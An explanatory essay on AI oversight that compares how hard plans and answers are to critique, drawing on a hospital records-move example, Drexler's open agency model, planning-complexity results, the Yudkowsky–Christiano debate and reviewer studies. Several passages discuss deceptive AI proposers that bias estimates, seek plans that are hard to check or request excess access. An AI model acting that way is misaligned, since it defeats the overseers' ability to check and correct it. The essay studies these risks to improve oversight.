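# Why consequential plans are harder to critique than single answers

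## How does reviewing a plan differ from reviewing an answer?

AI oversight means checking what AI systems produce and correcting or stopping it where it is wrong. Much of it follows a pattern people already use on one another, for instance in peer review. A *proposer* puts forward an answer or a plan, a *critic* looks for flaws in it, and a *judge* hears both and accepts or rejects the proposal. The proposer and the critic can each be a person or an AI system.

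Judges need critics because AI systems now produce work that the person in charge could not have produced, and often could not assess as a whole even with a free week. With a good critic, the judge may not have to. Suppose a critic objects that a program crashes whenever its input file is empty. A judge who can't program can still test this by running the program on an empty file. This is a *checkable objection*, one the judge can test now, without waiting for anyone to act on the proposal. Using a critic is worthwhile when testing the objection takes much less effort than redoing the work. If the critic raises no objection, the judge learns far less, only that this critic found nothing. How reassuring that is depends on how able and willing the critic was to find something. Researchers have run experiments on this with AI critics.

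A *plan* is a set of actions, possibly conditional on events, meant to achieve a goal from a given starting situation. A plan is *consequential* when its value lies in its effects on the world and its failure would cause significant harm or loss. Its *horizon* is the number of steps, or the length of time, between its start and the outcome by which people judge it. Criticising a plan requires a *world model*, a representation in a mind or a program that predicts what follows from an action in a given situation. A ward manager, for example, uses one when she expects the beds to fill up in January.

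People now give AI agents (systems that carry out a task through many actions) longer tasks than they used to. In May 2026, more than 70% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gave it a task that would take a person over an hour, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR now finds recent models able to finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. But agents still often fail at long tasks. On research tasks inside OpenAI, their success rate in October was 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% for those that would take four to eight, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

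METR's "time horizon" is easy to confuse with the horizon of a plan. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent succeeds with a given probability, so it measures how difficult a task is. A plan's horizon is the time the plan covers, so a nine-month plan has a nine-month horizon even if a model writes it in four minutes. The tasks behind METR's definition are also self-contained, and a program can score them. When METR later added tasks that no program could score, such as designing an AI evaluation for METR's own research, its staff had to grade the results themselves, and Faisal reports that they found none good enough to use.

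### A query and a records move

Take an invented hospital, whose director has two pieces of AI work to approve. One is an answer and the other is a plan.

The answer is a database query that, the proposer claims, lists every patient with a penicillin allergy. A critic can run it and check whether the output includes 50 patients whom the allergy clinic has already confirmed as allergic. If the query misses 5% of allergic patients, and the 50 are a fair sample of them, the chance that at least one of the 50 is missing from the output is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. With 100 known patients, it is above 99%.

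Suppose one patient is missing from the list. The critic opens the chart and finds that a nurse typed the allergy into a free-text note, while the query reads only the coded allergy field. The director cannot read database code, but can compare the chart with the list and see within two minutes that the critic is right. The proposer then rewrites the query and the critic runs it again.

Even this check can't prove that the list is complete. One missing patient is enough to show that it isn't, but finding fifty patients on it doesn't show that everyone is included, and a search of the records will miss any allergy that nobody wrote down. Errors are also dangerous, since a doctor who trusts a bad list may give penicillin to someone it could kill. The answer is still easier to review than a plan because the hospital can catch many of its errors before any doctor relies on it.

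The plan is to move all patient records to a new system in 20 steps over nine months. The hospital signs a supplier, cleans up its old records, trains the staff in months four to six, switches over on a single weekend in month seven, and shuts the old system down at step 20. The critic has no equivalent of the 50 known patients, because this hospital has never made this move.

The critic predicts that the supplier will not finish the link to the pharmacy by month five, and the proposer replies that the contract has a penalty for lateness. The critic says ward staff will have forgotten their training by the switch-over, and the proposer points to the refresher sessions in step 13. The critic also worries that the one engineer who understands the old database will resign. Any of these predictions may turn out to be right, but the director cannot check them because the events have not happened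 yet. The director can only weigh how plausible each side sounds, and maybe which of them has been right before.

Some objections to the plan are as checkable as the absent patient, though. If the licence for the old system runs out in month seven, and step 17 copies files out of that system in month eight, the critic can lay the contract next to the schedule and the argument is over. A budget that does not add up is just as easy to expose, as is a training session on computers that arrive a month later. A plan contains a good many claims that are really answers, about contracts and dates and quantities, and a critic should do about as well on those as on the query. The trouble is in what remains once the critic has checked them, which is mostly a set of predictions. Four things make these hard to criticise:

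- The horizon is long, so small doubts accumulate. If each of the 20 steps had a 98% chance of going as written, independently of the others, the whole plan would go as written only about two times in three, and yet a critic who called any single step sound would usually be right.
- Some flaws become visible only in execution. No document records that the night nurses share one login to save time, and the hospital finds out when the new system locks them out.
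- Nobody observes the alternatives. If the move goes badly, the director will never see how a ward-by-ward move would have gone, or another year on the old system. (What would have happened under a different plan, or under none, is the *counterfactual consequence*.)
- Every objection depends on a world model, and the critic's may be wrong too. A critic who expects this supplier to be late because the last one was late may talk the director out of a good plan.

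Computer scientists have formal results on how hard plans are to check, but these results assume an agreed description of what every action does. The director has no such description of the supplier or the nurses.

### Drexler's open agency model

Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* is an early account of how people might organise AI systems for work like the records move. Drexler was arguing against a common picture of advanced AI, in which one agent forms its plans internally, possibly where nobody can read them, and then carries them out itself. A critic of such an agent has nothing to review until it acts.

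Drexler divides the job into roles instead. People state a goal in a prompt, which can include a budget and a rough sketch of the kind of plan they want. Several generative models (systems, such as large language models, that produce varied outputs on request) write plans, most of which are discarded. Diverse and independent critics compare and evaluate the plans. Task-focused agents carry out the chosen plan in increments, and separate monitors track the results so that people can revise the plan along the way. *Role Architectures*, Drexler's March 2023 follow-up, more explicitly assigns the choice of plan to people, with AI systems supplying evaluation and explanation.

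In the hospital example, one model might draft the single-weekend switch, another a ward-by-ward move, and a third a plan that keeps the old system readable for two more years. The critics could then compare the drafts, which is easier than finding fault with a single plan. The director would pick one draft, and agents and staff would start on its first few steps.

Drexler intends this model for projects like building a factory or developing a drug, which need many skills and technologies coordinated over time. He thinks a single agent may be efficient and harmless at board games or driving, where decisions come quickly and one person could do the job.

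Critics don't have to catch every mistake for the scheme to work. Drexler assumes AI systems that usually do approximately what people want and occasionally make serious mistakes, and *Role Architectures* proposes tolerating those faults by limiting the stakes of any specific proposal, evaluation or action. If the first increment is one ward, a critic who overlooks the shared logins has done little harm. This seems reasonable, but the scheme then relies less on the critics and much more on keeping each increment small, and a hospital may not be able to divide its move that way when all the wards depend on one pharmacy system. Both of Drexler's pieces are arguments about design, and neither reports a trial of the scheme.

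*Role Architectures* also says that proposing a long-term plan can be a short-term task. A model can write the plan in one session and carry no memory of it into the next. Drexler counts this as a safety advantage, since a system that works in short, separate sessions is easier to keep focused and predictable. But even if a model writes the records plan in minutes, the critic still has to think through nine months of consequences.

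In Drexler's model, the most important claim for critics is that people can inspect plans because the proposer has to write them out. Drexler expects this because one system writes the plan and others carry it out, so the description has to make sense to them as a series of actions. Humans may be able to read it as well, "with caveats", and a judge has good grounds to reject a plan that its proposer explains poorly. In the comments, a defender of the idea considered a harder case, a medical procedure using nanotechnology. The plan might run to terabytes of machine instructions, which no human could check, so the defender said other AI systems would have to check it. Only machines could read a plan of that size, so the human judge would again have to rely on critics.

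Another commenter on Drexler's post disputed the claim, arguing that Drexler had compared the open agency with a weak alternative. Any sensible developer of a single-agent system would make it write out its plans too, so the open agency has no special advantage here. The commenter also argued that a written plan is not enough under either design, because the plan may be deceptive. Reviewers would also need to examine the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while generating the plan, for evidence that the plan is not deceptive.

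The second complaint is more serious. Suppose step 12 of the records plan gives the transfer software administrator rights over every ward computer until the move is complete. A critic can't tell from that step whether the proposer asked for those rights because the transfer needs them. But the critic can often object without knowing the motive, here by making the checkable point that the transfer only has to read three tables in one database. Deception is harmful mainly where no such check exists, in the predictions about staff and suppliers, because a proposer could bias every estimate slightly without saying anything that a critic could show to be false. Evidence from activations might help with that if the methods for reading them were good enough, but it would not help with a proposer that sincerely but wrongly believes the supplier will deliver on time.

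A different commenter doubted that choosing among plans does much good, and used arithmetic to explain why. A proposal for an advanced task probably runs to kilobytes of text at least. People could read at most about four billion proposals, and choosing one of them conveys only 32 bits, or four bytes, of information about what they want. If the proposer instead wrote two versions at a time and people said which was better, the same four billion proposals would yield two billion bits. The commenter therefore wanted to rely more on feedback and less on selection. By this count, a director who picks one of three drafts conveys less than two bits, and a critic's paragraph about the pharmacy link conveys far more, which is a reason to ask critics for written objections as well as scores. But the count leaves out the veto, which can stop a disastrous plan with a single bit if the judge knows which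 plan is disastrous.

The critics' independence is also not guaranteed. Drexler stresses that the framework describes roles, not the systems that fill them, so one very capable model could in principle fill every role. *Role Architectures* adds that similar roles may need only different prompts. This makes critics easy to add, but the model that drafted the records plan and the model that reviews it may share the same assumptions about how hospitals work. If those assumptions leave out night nurses sharing a login, a different prompt is unlikely to correct the omission.

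## Is a plan harder to check than an answer even in principle?

Suppose the hospital director did have an agreed and accurate description of what every action does. Checking the records plan would then be pure computation. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, worked out how hard that computation is for several kinds of plan. They describe a planning problem as a set of possible states of the world, a starting state, a goal, and a list of actions with the probability of each result. The critic's problem is *plan evaluation*: does a given plan reach the goal with more than some chosen probability? The proposer's is *plan existence*: does any plan below a certain size do so? (A program that can decide this can also write the plan down without much more work.)

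### Checking and finding in a fully described world

The easiest plan to evaluate is a fixed sequence of actions whose effects are all certain. The checker starts from the first state, applies each action in turn and sees whether the goal holds at the end, so 20 steps take 20 updates. Checking such a plan is in P, the class of problems a program can decide in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Computer scientists roughly equate P with "feasible".

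Finding the sequence looks much harder. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ possible sequences. Clever methods skip most of them, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check quickly, and here the certificate is the plan. The *complete* problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it.

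A plan whose effects are certain is much like the answers people usually cite as easy to check. Wei gives Sudoku and crosswords as examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, uses the product of two 1,000-digit primes, whose factors take a split second to check but are practically impossible to find.

Chance makes a plan harder to check, though not in a small world. Littman and colleagues give the example of building a sand castle. Each attempt to dig a moat works half the time, and building the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. Digging twice and then building therefore succeeds with probability $\frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{4}=0.4375$. The calculation is short because this world has only four states (moat or no moat, castle or no castle).

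Every further yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states. A description of the hospital with 60 such facts, like whether the pharmacy link is ready, covers more than $10^{18}$ states. That is too many to list, so people would instead write down how each action changes each fact, which might take a few pages. In a world described this compactly, evaluating a fixed sequence of actions with chance effects is PP-complete. PP is a class of problems about programs that toss coins as they run and then accept or reject. Each problem comes down to whether more than half of the possible toss sequences end in acceptance. Finding one accepting sequence proves almost nothing, because the answer depends on how many others there are.

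The proof that evaluation is this hard uses a plan with just one step. Littman and colleagues take a logical formula with many yes-or-no variables and build a world in which a single action sets every variable at random and reaches the goal if the formula comes out true. The plan succeeds more than half the time exactly when most settings make the formula true, and deciding whether they do is a PP-complete problem. So a plan can be hard to evaluate without a long horizon. The switch-over weekend is only one step of the records plan, but that step alone could be this hard to evaluate if its success depends on 60 uncertain facts in a complicated enough way. A long horizon probably makes evaluation harder mainly by giving more facts time to become uncertain.

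Finding such a plan is NP$^{\text{PP}}$-complete. NP$^{\text{PP}}$ contains the problems that a program could solve by guessing a solution and checking it with the help of an instant solver for PP problems. In the formula version, the proposer must set some of the variables so that the formula is true for most random settings of the rest. Littman and colleagues find that if evaluating a kind of plan is complete for a class C, finding one is typically complete for NP$^{\text{C}}$. When actions have deterministic effects, C is P, and NP$^{\text{P}}$ is just NP. Uncertainty therefore makes the critic's job harder and the proposer's harder still, assuming these classes differ.

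Plans that leave the order of their steps open don't fit the pattern. Suppose the records plan lets ten wards move in any order. There are 3,628,800 possible orders, and a cautious critic wants to know how bad the worst one is. This problem is complete for co-NP$^{\text{PP}}$, the counterpart of NP$^{\text{PP}}$ in which "no" answers have certificates, so checking a plan is roughly as hard as finding one. But the proposer can always pick one order and submit that. In this model, fixing the order doesn't make the plan any worse, so a judge can reasonably insist on it.

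Plans with loops are even harder to check. An instruction such as "repeat the clean-up until no duplicates remain" may pass through an astronomical number of states before it stops, if it ever does. Checking plans with loops is PSPACE-complete even when every effect is certain. (PSPACE is the class of problems a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.) Finding such plans is also PSPACE-complete, so by this measure finding them is no harder than checking them.

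| Plan in a compactly described world | Checking it | Finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence, certain effects | P-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed sequence or branching plan, chance effects | PP-complete | NP$^{\text{PP}}$-complete |
| Order left open, worst order counts, chance effects | co-NP$^{\text{PP}}$-complete | NP$^{\text{PP}}$-complete |
| Loops, certain or chance effects | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

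### What simulated runs can settle

PP-completeness sounds worse for the critic than it often is, because an approximate answer is much cheaper. Given a compact description, a program can easily draw the next state at random with the right probabilities. It can therefore simulate the whole plan, note whether the run reached the goal, and repeat. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the share of successful runs lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true success rate, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once the number of runs reaches

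$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

A margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence requires 738 runs. The formula doesn't include the number of steps or uncertain facts, so 738 runs are enough for both the sand castle and the hospital, though each hospital run takes longer.

This doesn't contradict the hardness result, which concerns an exact threshold. With 20 facts that each depend on a coin toss, a plan's success rate can exceed 50% by as little as $1/2^{20}$, about one in a million. Detecting that margin by simulation would take around two trillion runs, so it would be quicker to try all of the million or so combinations. A director who wants to know whether the chance is nearer 90% or 70% doesn't need that precision.

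Rare disasters are a bigger problem, because a margin of 5 points hides them. Suppose the move wipes the allergy records in 1 run out of 1,000. The probability that $n$ runs all leave the records intact is $0.999^n$, which first falls below 5% when $n$ reaches 2,995. So the critic needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to rule out a 1-in-1,000 disaster at 95% confidence, and about three million to rule out a one-in-a-million disaster. On one machine, at a minute per run, 3,000 runs take a little over two days and three million take nearly six years.

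These figures all assume that the simulator is accurate. If it leaves out the night nurses' shared login, all three million runs will leave it out too.

Sampling helps the proposer less than the checker, because it scores one plan at a time and the proposer still has to search among plans. According to Littman and colleagues, nobody had shown that accepting an approximate solution found by simulation makes the worst cases of planning easier.

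### Twenty assumptions at 95% each

Reviewers often have a list of assumptions and a rough idea of how likely each one is, but they rarely have a simulator of the whole plan. Suppose the records plan rests on 20 assumptions, each with an independent 95% chance of holding, and fails if any of them is wrong. The chance that they all hold is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. For the whole plan to have a 95% chance of succeeding, each assumption would need about a 99.7% chance of holding, and few people can tell 95% from 99.7% by judgement.

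Checking the assumptions one at a time doesn't help much either. Proving that one holds raises the plan's chance of success from 36% to 38%.

Correlation between the assumptions can raise or lower the plan's chance of working. If all 20 always hold or fail together, the plan has a 95% chance. If exactly one always fails, and each is equally likely to be that one, the plan never works, even though each assumption still has a 95% chance of holding. In real projects, failures probably tend to share causes. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the supplier is competent, and each assumption has a 99% chance of holding if the supplier is competent and a 59% chance if not. Each assumption then still has a 95% chance overall, but the plan works about 74% of the time.

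The critic would now do much better to ask whether the supplier is competent, because the answer will either raise the plan's chance of success to 82% or lower it to practically zero. So a critic with limited time should probably look for the common cause before checking the list item by item.

The 36% figure also holds only if the plan cannot recover from a failed assumption, and some plans can. In the sand-castle world, Littman and colleagues give a plan that adjusts to how the digging went. It succeeds 46.9% of the time, compared with 43.75% for the fixed sequence, and takes fewer actions on average.

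### Refuting a plan and certifying it

As with the one patient missing from the allergy list, a single flaw such as the lapsed licence is enough to make the plan fail as written, even if the other 19 steps are good. To approve the plan, a reviewer has to be confident that all of it will work.

Complexity theory has the same asymmetry. A critic can show that a plan could end in disaster by describing one course of events, which the judge can check step by step. That makes "this plan can end in disaster" an NP-type claim. A single counterexample disproves the co-NP-type claim that the plan can never end in disaster, but no known method gives a short proof for every true claim of this type.

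The critic's advantage shrinks when the claim is about probability. Any plan with less than a 100% chance of success can fail in some way, so describing one possible failure doesn't refute the claim. The proposer can agree that the database engineer may resign and still put the plan's chances at 90%. To refute the claim that a plan succeeds more than half the time, the critic has to show that it fails at least half the time, which in the worst case is as hard as proving the claim.

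So the flaws critics can establish quickly are mostly those that would make the plan fail in nearly every scenario. A flaw that creates even a small chance of disaster may also be enough to reject the plan, but then the judge has to accept the critic's estimate of that chance.

A refuted plan may also be easy to repair. The proposer can move the copying in step 17 to month six, before the licence lapses, and resubmit the plan. The critic then still has to assess the plan's predictions.

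### A mate in three and a carcinogen

Some plans are easy to check. In chess, a mate in three is a plan for White to force checkmate on the third move whatever Black does. Written out in full, it gives White's first move, a second move for each of Black's replies, and a third move for each reply after that. If Black has about 30 legal moves each time, there are about 900 endings, and a program can check them all in well under a second. The rules of chess determine the effect of every move, so the critic doesn't need to predict anything about the world. Even in chess, though, longer plans are much harder to check this way, since a mate in ten would have about $2\times10^{13}$ endings.

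Some answers, however, are very hard to check. "Does this chemical cause cancer?" has a one-word answer, and a proposer who says "no" has given the critic little to test. Suppose the chemical causes cancer in 1% of animals and toxicologists feed it to 50 rats. The chance that it gives none of them cancer is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. They would need about 300 rats for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and they would still have to distinguish it from the tumours that rats get anyway. The disaster arithmetic applies here too. The critic can't speed up the check by running a program, because the answer's truth depends on what happens in many bodies over a long time.

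People can miss an error even when an argument is fully written out. Mathematicians could check every line of Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem (that four colours are enough for any map), yet they accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the flaw.

Plans therefore tend to be harder to check than answers, but not always. The difficulty depends on how much a plan or an answer relies on consequences that nobody has observed or can list. Plans for hospitals almost always rely on such consequences, while answers only sometimes do.

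### The dispute over checking and generating

In 2022 two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, disagreed about whether people could check the plans of an AI system more capable than themselves. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* lists 43 reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Point 30 concerns plans for a "pivotal act", an action large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky argues that such a plan would work because the AI had figured out things about the world that people don't know, so people couldn't predict the plan's results from their own knowledge. He adds that if they could foresee all its effects, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in the relevant field. Elsewhere in the list he compares this to showing people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner, which they could read without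 understanding why the air comes out cold.

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, replied that this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in research and development checking is much easier than generating in virtually every domain. Asked for examples, Christiano said that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one, and that testing a new computer chip is much easier than building it. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, applies the same principle to critics: deciding whether a bug that someone has pointed out is real is much easier than finding it. (How large the gap is for AI models is a matter for experiments.)

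In many of Christiano's cases, the checker can test the work. The chip already exists, and a physics theory has to fit data physicists already have. Christiano also listed philosophy and futurism, which are closer to the records plan, but conceded that the evidence in those fields is less objective.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that the intuition that checking is easier than solving comes from problems in NP, which are selected by definition for being quick to check. His counterexample is the problem of deciding whether a program ever stops running. Anyone can write a program that stops, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it does.

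A commenter answered that a customer who asks for a program that stops and gets an unintelligible one can reject it and ask for another. Wentworth replied that this looks less promising when the proposer is searching for cases that fool the checker. He added that reviewing papers seems easy because reviewers don't have to catch every error, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty. The commenter said that nobody would feel competent to write papers then either. The commenter granted that proving software secure is hard, but said that confirming a correct report of a security hole is usually easy, citing a contest for innocent-looking malicious code in which laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone had pointed it out.

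That evidence bears on checkable objections, and much less on forecasts about suppliers and staff.

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, later extended the argument to delegation in general. He expects that if he researched the goods in his house deeply enough, he would find most of them bad in ways that buyers don't notice and manufacturers therefore have no reason to fix. He thinks that if people delegated AI safety research to AI systems, the results would usually have the same kind of unnoticed problems. One commenter replied that this attacks a different claim, because checking can be easier than generating without being easy. On this view, a refrigerator's hidden faults would count against the claim that checking is easier only if building a better refrigerator were easier than noticing them.

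Complexity results apply only when someone can define what counts as a solution, as another exchange under the post shows. Wentworth said that choosing the best refrigerator for his own long-term values is a problem outside NP. A commenter answered that it isn't a problem in the complexity theorist's sense, because nobody can write down what would count as a solution, even for a computer with unlimited time. Much of the records plan is like this. Its goal includes "good care during the move", which no list of yes-or-no facts defines.

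In 2026 a writer reviewing Yudkowsky's list called point 30 straightforwardly wrong. The writer said that AI models were by then much better than the writer at security research and could read an application's entire source code overnight, but that as of about April, the writer could have understood basically everything they did if they had explained it. A commenter defended Yudkowsky by pointing to the size of the plans he had in mind. People might in principle understand a design for machines that destroy only AI chips, but it could take them months or years to be sure the machines would leave everything else alone, and they might not have that long.

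The security example counts against the strong form of Yudkowsky's claim, since an AI can evidently outperform reviewers by being faster and more thorough while remaining understandable to them. But a reviewer can test a security patch the same afternoon, so it is more like the allergy query than a pivotal act.

Littman and colleagues' results support a premise on each side. For fixed and branching plans, finding one is at least as hard as checking one, as Christiano's view would suggest. But checking a plan can be infeasible even when it is easier than finding one, which is the premise Wentworth and Yudkowsky need. Littman and colleagues also mention that there could be worlds where every plan that works is too long to write down. In such a world, a judge who sent back every plan that was too hard to check would never get a working one. Yudkowsky in effect believes that the real world is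 like this for pivotal acts, and no theorem about planning can settle whether he is right.

The theorems also describe the worst case. Littman and colleagues mention early experiments in which random PP problems behaved much like random NP problems, which suggests that practical shortcuts may exist. A well-meaning proposer can choose a plan that is easy to check, but a deceptive one may look for the hard cases.

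The results also leave open whether reviewers can divide the work. When a plan's effects are certain, reviewers can easily split up the steps, because checking each one requires only the state that the previous step left behind. Christiano has hoped that AI oversight in general could work in a similar way, with each overseer looking at a small piece of the reasoning. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* objects that this suits formal proofs but not most reasoning, which involves building and testing models of the world, and that nobody can learn such a model from a small piece. In the hospital example, a reviewer who sees only the training in months four to six could confirm that every nurse has a place on a course, but could not tell whether the nurses will remember any of it in month seven.

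## Which flaws do reviewers miss until a plan is carried out?

We can learn what reviewers miss only by carrying out plans they have already judged and comparing the results with their judgements. Most organisations can't do this well because they carry out only the plans they approve, so nobody finds out whether the critics of a rejected plan were right. Two experiments in 2025 avoided this problem by assigning plans at random, so people also carried out plans that reviewers had disliked.

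### Research ideas before and after 100 hours of work

A research proposal is a plan whose worth depends on how the experiments turn out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out 43 proposals that reviewers had already scored, then asked new reviewers to score the results.

The proposals came from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), an earlier study in which 79 researchers scored ideas without knowing whether a human expert or an AI agent had written them. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas were about new ways to prompt language models, and each was supposed to be small enough to finish in three months.

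Of the 43 ideas, 24 came from the AI agent and 19 from humans. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from them. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and the code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Mean score (1 to 10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
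|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Once reviewers could see the results, the effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points for the AI ideas and by 0.05 for the human ideas. On the reviewers' scale, 6 means noticeable improvements over existing methods in some settings, 5 means mixed results, and 3 means results mostly on par with those methods. So reviewers expected the typical AI idea to be a modest success, but its results were slightly worse than mixed.

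The scores before execution also did little to predict which ideas within each group would do well. The correlation between effectiveness scores before and after execution was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. For excitement about AI ideas, the correlation was −0.32, so the ideas that reviewers found more exciting before execution tended to score slightly lower afterward.

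The study is too small to show that reviewers' scores before execution are useless, though it gives no sign that high scores are informative. With only 24 ideas, an observed correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. Reviewers' scores are also noisy. According to *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), individual reviewers' scores for the same grant application often correlate very little, and scores that can't predict another reviewer's opinion of the same document are unlikely to predict the outcome of an experiment.

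### Other explanations for the drop

It seems more likely that reviewers liked something about AI proposals that had little to do with whether they would work than that regression to the mean explains the drop in scores. Adding more reviewers wouldn't remove a bias that they all share. Regression to the mean happens when people select proposals for their high scores. A director who picks the best-scoring of ten drafts should expect new reviewers to score it lower, even if nothing else has changed, because part of its high score is luck. But Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random, so they didn't select the AI ideas for their scores. AI ideas had also scored higher on average in the earlier study, which had 49 ideas in each group, so their lead was probably more than luck.

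The later reviewers also used different standards. They were judging finished papers and paid much more attention to the experiments, which may be why the overall score of the human ideas fell by 0.63 although their other scores barely moved. But a stricter standard should lower both groups' scores, and the AI ideas' scores fell further on every measure, by about 1 point more on novelty and 1.8 points more on effectiveness. These differences are statistically significant and are the study's strongest evidence.

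The fall in novelty scores is odd, since running an experiment doesn't make a method less new. A method may look more like earlier work once someone has written it out in full. Or poor results may have made reviewers harsher about everything, in which case the separate scores partly measure general disappointment. Changes in novelty scores did correlate closely with changes in the overall score (0.81).

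*IdeaScientist* (2026) points out that the results of all such studies depend on both the quality of an idea and the skill of whoever implements it. Here the reviewers rated the two groups almost equally on code quality and on faithfulness to the original idea, so weak implementation probably doesn't explain the difference.

The study shows that reviewers overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones. It doesn't establish that the AI ideas were worse. Human ideas scored higher on every measure after execution, but with one data point per idea, none of those differences is significant.

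### What the earlier reviewers had overlooked

Before execution, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and scored the proposal on that basis. One called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" and added that if the method failed, there might not be a paper at all. After execution, almost every review discussed the results. For instance, one reviewer gave an AI idea a low score because it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy, which nobody could have known from the proposal.

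Other flaws were already in the proposals. Reviewers of the proposals hardly mentioned missing baselines (the existing methods a new one has to beat), unusual metrics or high computing costs, but reviewers of the finished papers complained about all three. One AI idea relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. Another included a comparison that requires access to a model's internals, although the experiment used models that outsiders can only query. A critic could probably have confirmed either flaw in a few minutes.

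So carrying out the plans exposed many flaws that a more careful reviewer could have raised as checkable objections. Reviewers probably missed them because they can skim past the name of a dataset, while the person running the experiment has to download it.

Reviewers also gave some proposals credit for steps that researchers later dropped. An AI idea about adapting answers to different cultures included ratings by native speakers and cultural experts, which one reviewer praised as a possible major contribution. The researcher assigned to the idea replaced these people with an AI judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Researchers made the same replacement in 6 of the 24 AI ideas and in none of the human ones. Leaving those six out hardly changes the results, so these replacements explain only a little of the drop.

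The scores also leave out at least one failure. One participant found an idea so vague that carrying it out meant inventing the method, and the organisers dropped that project.

### Newer models and automated execution

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is old by the standards of late 2026, and its successors may write better plans. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the human researchers with an automated system that turns ideas into code and runs the experiments. The system completed over 90% of the ideas from two Claude 4.5 models in one of its two settings.

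In the other setting, models proposed ways to improve the training of a small model for mathematics. The existing method reached 48.0% accuracy. Ideas that ran averaged between 44% and 48%, depending on the model and the kind of idea, even though the models could see earlier results when proposing new ideas. The best idea reached 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% that the best student achieved on the same assignment in a Stanford course. This result came from removing two of the existing method's standard corrections and then carefully tuning the settings.

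It is hard to guess from the descriptions which ideas will work. One idea from Claude 4.5 Sonnet was to find the words in a question that contributed most to a correct answer and strengthen the training signal for them. Another was to keep a running store of facts and intermediate results while the model solved a problem. Both sound reasonable, but the second reached 58.0%, while the first reached only 45.2%, which is worse than changing nothing. Reviewers didn't score the ideas before the study tested them, so we don't know how many of the failures a good critic would have caught.

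*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared proposals from newer models with human papers from 2026. Its reviewers scored the AI proposals 20 points lower on expected success but only 4 points lower on presentation. Reviewers in 2024 had expected AI ideas to work better than human ones, so reviewers may have become harder to impress. But the *IdeaTaste* reviewers also flagged 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, compared with 39% of the human papers, and may have scored the proposals lower for that reason.

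AI reviewers have a similar problem with proposals. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 1,099 research proposals taken from conference submissions, without the results. On average, the models approved 74% of the proposals whose papers had received low scores for soundness. Telling the models to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong mostly made them reject more proposals of all kinds. They then approved 20% of the weak proposals and 36% of the good ones.

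The conference reviewers had seen the results, so some of these flaws may have been invisible in the proposals. To test this, Ho and colleagues had machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The models still approved about 65% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound. This suggests that experts could see many of the flaws in the proposals alone and that the models missed them.

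*IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined flaws that came up only when someone tried to build a method. It collected 163 cases in which programmers got stuck because a description left out or blurred a necessary detail. Given only the description, the best of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, identified the right gap in 16% of cases and named a different problem in two thirds. But when told where the gap was, it asked a question that would resolve the gap in about 81% of cases.

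The 16% figure probably slightly understates how well the model finds flaws, because the model had to classify each flaw as well as describe it. On 50 cases where it only had to describe the flaw, it found 40%, and human evaluators did much better on the same cases. In one case the model missed, the method's description left out one operation from an otherwise complete calculation, and the model declared the method ready to build. The omission would have changed the results without causing an error message.

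### Planorama and the Auckland Aces

Flaws can stay hidden even in a plan that takes three minutes to carry out. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested two AI-written plans for each of 300 maths and trivia questions. They built an interface called Planorama, where 126 users saw both plans for a question and chose the one they thought would help them more. Users then received one of the two at random and followed it step by step, with a calculator or a web search, to answer the question. In total, they carried out plans 4,388 times.

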